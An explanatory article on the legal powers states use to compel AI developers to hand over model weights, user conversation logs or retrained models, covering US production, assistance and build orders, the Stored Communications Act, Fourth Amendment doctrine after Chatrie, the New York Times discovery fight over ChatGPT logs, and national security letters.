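# Legal compulsion of AI developers to hand over weights, logs or modified models

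## What a state can demand from an AI developer

States have long had legal powers to make companies cooperate. A court can order a bank to produce a customer's records, police can require a telephone company to help with a wiretap, and in an emergency a government can order a factory to fill its orders first. Companies that develop large AI models now hold things that investigators, intelligence services and armies want, and they are subject to the same powers. It is less clear how far those powers extend, because legislators wrote most of these laws for documents, telephone lines and physical goods, and a trained AI model doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories.

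Compulsion here means a demand that a developer must obey or face a penalty. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and Meta, so United States law governs most of the important cases. The demands vary considerably with what the state wants.

### Weights, conversation logs and fine-tunes

A language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, which are numbers set in training. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has many billions of them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts advanced chips, which a government could plausibly treat as scarce materials, with weights, which are software that a holder can copy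 and distribute at will.

A state that has a model's weights no longer needs the developer. It can run the model on its own machines, keep its queries private, continue using the model after a dispute with the developer, and train it further. The developer has no technical means of taking back an ordinary copy. The weights don't include the separate software that developers run alongside their models, such as classifiers that check prompts and replies for forbidden content. Refusals and other safeguards that the model learned in training are part of the weights, but a skilled team can remove many of them through further training.

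Other companies often hold a copy of a developer's model weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. It runs each provider's models in a separate account that the provider cannot enter, as AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An official who wanted the weights of such a model might therefore consider serving the order on the host. An official needs no order to get weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

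Conversation logs are the stored prompts and replies, along with the account and connection records that link them to a person. Investigators want them mainly to learn about the user. Who holds them depends on how the user reached the model. When someone uses a developer's own chatbot, the developer holds the log. When someone uses another business's product built on the model, that business may keep its own log, and the cloud host may keep another.

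Which company holds a customer's logs can depend on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable models to be kept for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it uses the data to study jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. For customers who use Fable through Bedrock, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps the prompts and replies for up to 30 days, may have people review them, and does not pass them to Anthropic. By default, AWS keeps no such data for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The safety measure has therefore created a month of records that investigators can ask for, but an order served on Anthropic for a Bedrock customer's conversations would probably produce nothing.

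A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further to change its behavior. It may contain information from a company's internal documents, write in a house style, or refuse fewer requests. Developers make fine-tunes for themselves and for customers, and many sell a service that lets customers make their own. The business customer then typically decides who uses the fine-tune, while the files stay on the developer's or host's servers. A state's investigators may want an existing fine-tune as evidence of what a company trained it to do. Its army or intelligence services are more likely to want a new one that will do work the standard model refuses to do.

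### Four forms of access

Officials and companies use "access to the model" to describe arrangements that leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

| Form of access | Whose machines | What the state can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The state's | Run, copy, study and retrain the model indefinitely | Only what a law or contract promises |
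| A model hosted on government machines | The state's | Run the model on secret data; copy or alter it only as far as the terms and any technical locks allow | Contract rights and whatever controls it built into the installation |
| Use through an interface | The developer's or a cloud host's | Send prompts and receive replies | The weights, the surrounding filters and usually the power to cut off service |
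| Inspection on the developer's premises | The developer's | Examine files, records and tests, and question staff | Custody of everything the inspectors look at |

A state can use a model through an interface, as ordinary customers do. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field). OpenAI operates and updates its own safety software, keeps engineers with security clearances involved, and does not supply what it calls "guardrails off" models. OpenAI argues that this design lets it check for itself whether the department keeps to the agreed limits, an argument that depends on the weights staying somewhere OpenAI can reach.

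A developer that hosts its models on government machines gives up part of that. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced a partnership to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that Microsoft would help and that scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the system. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model for national-security research. The planned subjects included the ageing of plutonium.

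The August announcement mentions the model but not its weights. Running the model on Venado's processors requires loading the weights into Venado's memory, so OpenAI's weights were on a government machine. The announcement does not specify whether laboratory staff can copy the weights or train the model further. If they can, the arrangement is close to a full transfer, but OpenAI keeps considerable control if contract terms or encryption prevent them from doing so.

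### Production, assistance and build orders

A state can use three kinds of order to seek the same thing from a developer. Suppose a company called Harrow has a model that can read thousands of messages in minutes. Police have seized the phones of a suspected arms-smuggling ring and want to use the model to read the messages on them. Harrow's contracts forbid using the model for police surveillance, and the company has trained the model to refuse many requests to profile private individuals.

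The police could seek a production order, which requires a developer to hand over something it already holds. They would ask for the weights and run the model themselves. Harrow would have to do little more than copy some files, and would then have no practical say in how the police used them.

An assistance order would instead require Harrow to help with the search using its existing means. Harrow would open an account for the police, waive its usage restrictions (contract terms that forbid certain uses), and perhaps lend an engineer to load the messages. The weights would stay on Harrow's servers, but its staff would be taking part in a criminal investigation. Waiving the restrictions would not change the model, so it would still refuse whatever it had refused before.

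If the model's refusals were the obstacle, the police would need a build order, which requires a developer to create something it does not have. Harrow's engineers would have to train a version of the model that profiles people on request, which the company had decided not to make.

Much of the legal argument concerns the boundary between assistance and building. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines that boundary under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. A government that wants a model without its usage restrictions can argue that it is asking for an existing product on new terms. The developer can answer that the restrictions are part of the product and that nobody has ever bought the model without them. Rozenshtein regards that dispute as open,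 though the statute's breadth arguably favours the government. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so the government's position is weaker there.

These categories matter less once the state has the weights. A police force or intelligence service with its own machine-learning staff could obtain the weights under a production order and do the retraining itself, so it would never have to win the harder argument for a build order. A developer worried about having to weaken its model should probably worry about production orders first. This holds only for states with the staff and processors to use the weights. A small police force that can't run a frontier model would gain very little from a copy and would be better served by an assistance order.

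### The parts of an order

A lawyer advising Harrow would analyse any of these orders in much the same way, starting with the legal authority. An official who cannot point to a statute or another recognised power is only making a request. The lawyer would then identify the order's target, since an order addressed to Harrow does not automatically bind its cloud host or its customers, and its object, meaning exactly what Harrow must hand over or do. Handing over "all records of this account" is a very different burden from handing over "the model".

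The standard of proof is what an official has to show and to whom. In the United States, a judge can issue a search warrant only after finding probable cause, roughly a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An agency issuing an administrative subpoena usually needs to show only that the material is relevant to a lawful inquiry. The developer's lawyer would also check for a gag order, a legal ban on disclosing that the demand exists or what it requires.

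Penalties range from fines to prosecution, and refusing an order under the Defense Production Act can be a crime. This threat affects how developers challenge orders. Rozenshtein expects a developer that resisted an order under the Act to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can arrive within days. This works tolerably well for access through an interface, because the developer can close the account if it wins. It works badly for weights because, even if a judge orders the agency to delete its copy, the developer may be unable to confirm that no other copy exists.

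Outsiders often cannot see all of these parts of an order, even when they know it exists. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the order the same day, which made its target and object public, but according to Anthropic the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern behind it. The government had not published the letter when Just Security, a law and policy journal, examined the case in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein had to infer the legal basis and judged that the department was most likely relying on its export control regulations.

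### Compulsion and consent

Los Alamos obtained OpenAI's model by agreement, and states have obtained modified models the same way. In June 2025 Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models, which it had built for U.S. agencies working in classified environments, using their feedback (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). According to Anthropic, these models refuse less when they handle classified material, understand intelligence documents better, and went through the same safety testing as its other models.

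A build order against Harrow would similarly produce a version of a commercial model that refuses fewer of an agency's requests. Anthropic, however, made the decisions itself. It chose which refusals to relax, ran its own tests on the result, and could have declined the work. OpenAI, by contrast, says publicly that it will not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national-security work, and it criticises other laboratories for reducing theirs.

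Such arrangements are now common. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their technology on its classified networks. The terms of these arrangements are much harder to find. Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse. The Intercept, a news organisation, had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

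A developer that agrees to work with the government does not necessarily keep more control over its model than one acting under an order. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that national-security staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI published in February 2026, under which it updates its own classifiers and keeps full discretion over its safety software. A company that gave up those powers by contract could have less say over its model than Harrow would have under a narrow assistance order, although Harrow would have had no choice about taking part.

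Officials also ask developers for access without legally compelling them. In June 2026 the US government was reportedly urging Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). A deputy director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, later said the agency wanted access to "all" models, under a testing programme that DiMolfetta (2026) describes as voluntary in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

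As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have compelled a developer to hand over the weights of a frontier model. The Pentagon came closest to compelling supply in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the dispute was mainly about the terms on which the military could use Claude. The June directive instead forced Anthropic to withhold its models from people. One likely reason for the lack of known cases is that American agencies have been able to get most of what they wanted by contract. The evidence is mostly American, and a developer may have received an order that it was forbidden to disclose.

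## Orders for users' conversations

Investigators routinely obtain users' data from AI companies. Government agencies sent OpenAI several hundred requests in the first half of 2026, and a federal court has made the company give millions of chats to newspapers that are suing it. These are all production orders, and the dispute is over how much an investigator or litigant must show to get one.

### What the Stored Communications Act requires

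American investigators mostly work under the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other data held by outside companies. The Act bars those companies from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications, except in emergencies and a few other cases, and it lists the orders that can force disclosure. If detectives believe that a suspect planned a fraud using the chatbot of Harrow, the imaginary developer from the previous section, the order they need depends on which data they want.

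| Data | At a chatbot company | Order | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber information | Name, address, login times, network addresses, means of payment | Subpoena, usually without a judge's approval | Relevance to a lawful investigation |
| Other account records | Linked devices, features used, size of each message | Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
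| Contents | Prompts, replies, uploaded files | Search warrant | Probable cause, and a particular description of what the company must produce |

The last row describes current practice. The statute itself gives users less protection. It lets investigators use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, provided they notify the user, to get messages more than 180 days old and much of what people keep in remote storage. When it was passed in 1986, people downloaded their mail, and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, *United States v. Warshak*, technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for contents of any age.

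OpenAI follows that practice and promises to disclose user content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves it more room to accept something short of a warrant. Both companies can also disclose user data without an order in an emergency. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows this when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

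Investigators can stop a company from deleting evidence while they prepare their application. Anthropic explains in its report on government requests that an agency may ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days under section 2703(f). The request doesn't oblige Anthropic to disclose anything, but a user who deletes a conversation after the request arrives doesn't remove the preserved copy.

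### Whether a chatbot company is covered

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service offers the public storage or processing over a network, and Congress had in mind firms that processed other businesses' data on large computers. A chatbot company fits neither description well, because no other person receives the user's message and the company does much more with it than store it.

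Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act still applies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as contents. Pfefferkorn argues that a prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query, and that the model's reply also conveys the substance of the exchange.

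Pfefferkorn builds on work by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in digital surveillance. They read the Act's legislative history to mean that AI companies are at least remote computing services. Pfefferkorn concludes that the companies are one or both of the kinds of provider the Act covers, and that police therefore need a warrant for prompts and replies.

Pfefferkorn finds some sign that the federal government agrees. A Homeland Security agent who applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025 cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of provider in the supporting affidavit, without specifying which kind OpenAI was. She admits that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

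Her argument that chats are contents seems strong. The companies' status under the Act is less certain, and it affects how much protection the Act gives. The warrant rule applies to contents held by an electronic communication service only while they are in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. Courts have long disagreed about whether an opened email still qualifies. A chat history that a user returns to for months is not in transit, and it isn't obviously a backup.

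The rules for remote computing services fit a chat history better, but they protect contents only if the company holds them solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access them for other services. Pfefferkorn does not discuss this condition. A developer whose terms allow it to train new models on users' chats arguably does not meet it. A court could hold that training is part of the processing service, though that would stretch the statute's wording.

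If a court decided that Harrow was neither kind of provider, Harrow could voluntarily give chats to the police, subject to its own contracts and other privacy laws. Detectives could also demand the chats with a grand jury subpoena, and the user would have to rely mainly on the Constitution for protection. Private litigants could subpoena Harrow for the chats too. They normally can't do this with a provider the Act covers, because the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so someone suing a Gmail user normally has to seek the messages from the user instead of from Google.

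If chatbots fell outside the Act, the government would also lose the ability to freeze an account under section 2703(f). Its warrants might not reach the company either, because an ordinary federal search warrant generally covers only property in the issuing judge's own district, whereas the Act lets a court order disclosure from a provider elsewhere. The agent who sought the 2025 warrant worked in Portland, Maine, OpenAI is in San Francisco, and the affidavit relied on the Act to establish the court's jurisdiction. The government's interest in keeping these powers is probably a better reason to expect it to go on treating AI companies as covered than the citations in one affidavit.

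### The Fourth Amendment argument

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search for criminal evidence. The amendment would bind them even if the Stored Communications Act did not. But it applies only if taking chats from a company counts as a search of the user, and the argument that it does depends on several premises.

In *Warshak*, an appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails, even though their internet provider is able to read them. The government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his provider without a warrant. The court compared email with letters and telephone calls, which also pass through the post office or a company, and held that the government needed a warrant even if the Stored Communications Act allowed it to obtain the emails without one.

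The argument also requires that people keep their Fourth Amendment rights in data that a company stores for its own purposes. Under the third-party doctrine, however, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else takes the risk that the recipient will pass it to the government. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile network.

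The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users, then fuller records for nine, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search when they acquired the data.

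Justice Kagan's opinion for five justices helps chatbot users in several ways. It compares Google's location records with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and the majority replied that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the quantity. By the same reasoning, obtaining a single short chatbot conversation would count as a search. The government also argued that Chatrie chose to switch on an optional feature. The majority answered that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

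The remaining premise is that chats are like emails and documents and have little in common with bank records. This is easy to defend on grounds of sensitivity. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that people bring ChatGPT things such as letters to a partner, questions about their immigration status, and their personal finances.

A prosecutor's best reply is that a person who types a prompt wants OpenAI's system to read it and act on it, much as a bank customer hands over a cheque for the bank to process. Gmail, by contrast, carries a message to somebody else, and a phone records its location in the background. The Supreme Court described location data as not truly shared in the sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it", and a prompt arguably is shared in that sense. The user can answer that wanting a machine to process words is different from wanting the company's staff to know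 them. The majority used documents and calendar entries as examples of private material, even though Google's software processes those too.

That answer is weaker when a company tells users that its staff may read their chats. The *Warshak* court said that a provider's announcement that it would audit and monitor its customers' email might defeat their expectation of privacy. Many AI developers screen conversations for misuse, and Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. If a developer posts a notice about monitoring for safety reasons, prosecutors could use it to argue that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

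The user still seems to have the better argument after *Chatrie*. A court that protects a calendar entry would need an unusual reason not to protect a conversation about someone's marriage. But the ruling covers only location data and refers throughout to mobile phones, so a person typing at a desktop computer can rely only on its reasoning. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". He would ask instead whether the data are the user's own "papers" or "effects". Under that approach, courts would have to decide whose paper a chat is when the company's model wrote half of it.

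None of this does much to protect names, payment details or login times. These look like the records in *Miller* and *Smith*, so investigators will probably keep getting them with subpoenas.

### Searches that begin with a prompt

Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* examines the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which a Homeland Security agent obtained and the journalist Thomas Brewster revealed in October 2025. An undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators then asked OpenAI to find the account behind them and supply the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI apparently answered with a spreadsheet, and the government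 has since arrested a suspect.

The warrant does well on the Fourth Amendment's two main requirements, probable cause and particularity. The administrator had personally described the prompts, so the agent had probable cause to connect whoever typed them with the sites. The warrant was also very specific, covering the account that had entered one particular prompt and received two particular, lengthy replies. Chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next, so a long reply is almost unique to one conversation. Pfefferkorn considers the request properly limited. The demand for the user's other conversations seems a little more open to challenge, since it reached chats that the undercover agent had never heard about.

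A request to identify everyone who typed a given prompt is much harder to justify. Police already make such demands of search engines, using what lawyers call reverse keyword warrants. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant to identify everyone who googled a particular street address. The results might include an arsonist, but they would also include party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. She calls the chatbot version a reverse prompt warrant.

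The main legal dispute is about what the probable cause must relate to. In *Chatrie* the government argued that it needed only probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the crime. On that view a reverse prompt warrant is fairly easy to get, because a developer's logs very likely contain the culprit's question. Critics of reverse warrants say police need a reason to suspect each person whose data they take, and a reverse warrant can almost never meet that test.

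The Supreme Court left the question to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had held in 2024 that the Constitution "categorically prohibited" geofence warrants, according to *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found at least the later stages of the *Chatrie* search unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whose data to examine more closely without giving them any criteria.

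Prompts raise two difficulties that locations do not. The first is that people phrase the same question in countless ways, so a demand for one exact prompt would miss most of the people who asked the question. Police would be tempted to ask for all prompts "about" a subject, and someone at the company would then have to decide which prompts count, or use another model to sort them. A judge would probably struggle to call that a particular description. The second difficulty is anonymity. Google's geofence procedure gave people some protection by withholding names until the last stage, but the private part of a chat is the text, which police would read at the first stage.

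Courts may still admit evidence obtained through an unlawful warrant. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A company's response to an order can therefore matter more than a court's review years later. Justice Jackson noted that the police first asked for fuller data on all 19 devices and reduced the number only because Google insisted.

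Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. OpenAI has a ground for resisting similar warrants, since its policy has required that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but it is unclear whether it would refuse in a murder case. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can presumably find many.

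### How often investigators ask

So far the numbers are small but growing fast. OpenAI separates requests for content, such as prompts and replies, from requests for account details.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The earliest figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024, and the newest from its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI appears to have posted the 2026 figures shortly before the half-year ended, so the final totals may be higher. Even so, content requests rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. Requests of all kinds remain rare, at roughly one for every million weekly ChatGPT users.

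According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts. It granted one of ten emergency requests, which a company is free to decline. The totals cover government agencies generally, so they are an imperfect count of criminal investigations. Developers may report intelligence demands, such as national security letters, separately, as Anthropic does once a year after a year's delay.

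An order can cover one account or many. A warrant for one suspect's account and a warrant for everyone who asked about a poison would each count as one request. The difference would show only in the number of accounts, which OpenAI's half-yearly reports give as a total for each type of request.

### Civil discovery and the New York Times case

By far the largest compelled disclosure of chatbot conversations has come from a civil copyright case. In American civil litigation, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A court will enforce the demand if the material is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The side demanding evidence does not have to show probable cause, and the judge weighs privacy as one consideration among others.

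The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. They say OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them for users, which the lawyers call regurgitation. Stored conversations are the obvious place to look for examples of regurgitation, and in May 2024 the publishers asked for the chat logs related to their content.

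A year later they obtained a preservation order. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the case's pretrial disputes, told OpenAI to keep and segregate output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, so the order overrode a choice the company had offered its users, none of whom were parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025. By then the order had preserved deleted conversations that OpenAI would otherwise have erased, and an investigator with a warrant could in principle have asked for them too.

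The parties then argued over how many logs to examine. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and it told the court it could not search their text without decompressing them. Both sides therefore accepted that they would work from a sample. According to OpenAI, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before settling for 20 million. In August they picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove identifying details.

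In October 2025 a disagreement emerged over how the sample would be used. OpenAI intended to search it and produce the matches, while the publishers wanted all 20 million conversations. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, which OpenAI denied having made. Judge Wang sided with the publishers on 10 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's evidence.

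OpenAI protested two days later in a letter that Willison (2025) quotes. It argued that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users, and that AI companies should get the same treatment. OpenAI made a more detailed formal objection on 24 November.

OpenAI objected first on relevance. The publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would match their requests. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, and OpenAI would have to hand over all the others too. It offered to find the matches with search terms instead. A judge in the same district had ordered that method in *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a dispute over users' chats with a weight-loss app, where the sample was 8,000 times smaller.

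OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the trial judge had not limited it to the relevant ones. The appeals court added that a protective order was not enough to safeguard the people recorded. OpenAI argued that removing names is not enough either. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymous users, and two reporters from the New York Times, OpenAI's opponent in the dispute, identified one of them.

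The objection did not invoke the Stored Communications Act, which is a little surprising. If Pfefferkorn is right that chats are contents under the Act, its lack of an exception for civil discovery looks like a natural argument against the order. Removing names from chats does not obviously stop them from being contents. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate policy for civil demands, in which it promises to produce user data only as the law permits and to notify users first where it can.

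Judge Wang refused to reconsider, for reasons set out in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). She reasoned that logs containing nothing from the publishers could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. She found three safeguards sufficient to protect privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. She also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors who are suing it in a related class action, and OpenAI challenged that order too in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

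Her point about relevance is stronger than OpenAI's percentages make it look. OpenAI had publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug". Testing that claim requires seeing the ordinary conversations as well as the matches, to learn what people use ChatGPT for and to check what OpenAI's search terms missed. But an independent expert could have run both sides' searches and checked a smaller random sample for misses, so the publishers may not have needed their own copy of every conversation.

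Judge Stein's treatment of *Rajaratnam* is less convincing. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of Bloomberg Law's coverage, indicates that he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had submitted their conversations voluntarily. Less than six months later, the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* gave very little weight to a user's decision to switch on a service. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, since *Chatrie* concerns police searches and civil discovery has its own rules. But a judge facing the same objection today would probably need to say more about why typing into a chatbot reduces a person's privacy.

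OpenAI redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that on 15 January 2026 Judge Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the redactions quickly and remove less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. The right amount of redaction is not obvious, because personal details appear throughout a conversation about someone's illness or divorce, and removing enough to protect the user may also remove what a lawyer needs to read.

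On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation, which makes them better evidence of what the models did without one. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. The judge ordered the handover before the privacy arrangements were settled, and left the parties to discuss them at a confidential conference that Friday.

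On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations and went on deleting logs after the preservation order. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court about its search tools. In May 2025, OpenAI had declared that its infrastructure could not search a large set of output logs for specific content. The publishers say that an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this when they questioned him for a second time in April 2026. Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so the claim is hard to assess. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried as *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

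The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, to find that the full logs contain substantial regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. The dispute about search tools also matters to the police, because a tool that can find a newspaper article in billions of stored chats could also find a prompt. A developer with such a tool cannot tell a judge that a reverse prompt warrant is technically impossible to carry out. OpenAI had already used chat text to identify one account for the Homeland Security agent, though nobody outside the company knows how, and it may have searched only recent conversations.

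As of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the copyright claims without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were by then asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

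## National security letters, intelligence directives and gag orders

Spy agencies and counter-terrorism agents also seek users' conversations, under separate laws that keep most of their demands secret. The FBI can't lawfully use the best known of these demands, the national security letter, to read a suspect's messages, though many people believe it can. Foreign-intelligence orders, which are less familiar, do cover prompts and replies.

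### What a national security letter can obtain

A national security letter is a production order that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, usually called section 2709, lets the FBI's director sign one, or a delegate who is at least a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and the letter must identify a particular person, entity, telephone number or account.

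Congress could let the FBI issue these letters without a judge's approval because the records they cover are so limited. The statute lists a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records. These resemble the bank and telephone records that the Supreme Court left unprotected in *Miller* and *Smith*. When the FBI asked whether it could also get similar details, such as a subscriber's date of birth, the Justice Department's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008) answered that the list is exhaustive. On that reading, a letter can't be used to obtain a customer's conversations. Nor does the list cover a model's weights, which are not customer records.

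The belief that national security letters can compel more probably comes from cases where the FBI asked for more. In 2004 it served a letter on Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small New York internet company called Calyx. According to Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed*, the FBI sought a customer's account details, merchandise orders and phone location. According to ABA Journal, it also requested anything else Merrill considered an "electronic communication transactional record", which he thought could include web browsing history. The FBI withdrew the demand in 2006.

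That phrase about transactional records is disputed because it appears in the part of section 2709 that requires companies to comply, but not in the list of what the FBI may request. Some internet companies began refusing to supply such records in 2009, relying on the Justice Department's own opinion, according to a report by the department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI replied that the opinion lets it obtain the internet equivalent of telephone billing records. For a chatbot, that might mean the time and length of each session, but it wouldn't include the text. The FBI's internal policy lists a request for content as a violation that agents must report.

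When companies refused, agents could ask a court for a business-records order under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The inspector general found that this took 30 to 40 days, compared with a few hours for an urgent letter. Congress let the section 215 power expire in March 2020, so agents now need a subpoena or another kind of court order.

Section 2709 binds a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and does not mention remote computing services. If a court classified an AI developer such as Harrow only as a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act, the developer could also argue that the letter did not bind it. The FBI could still learn something about the customer from a bank, since other statutes authorise letters for financial and credit records.

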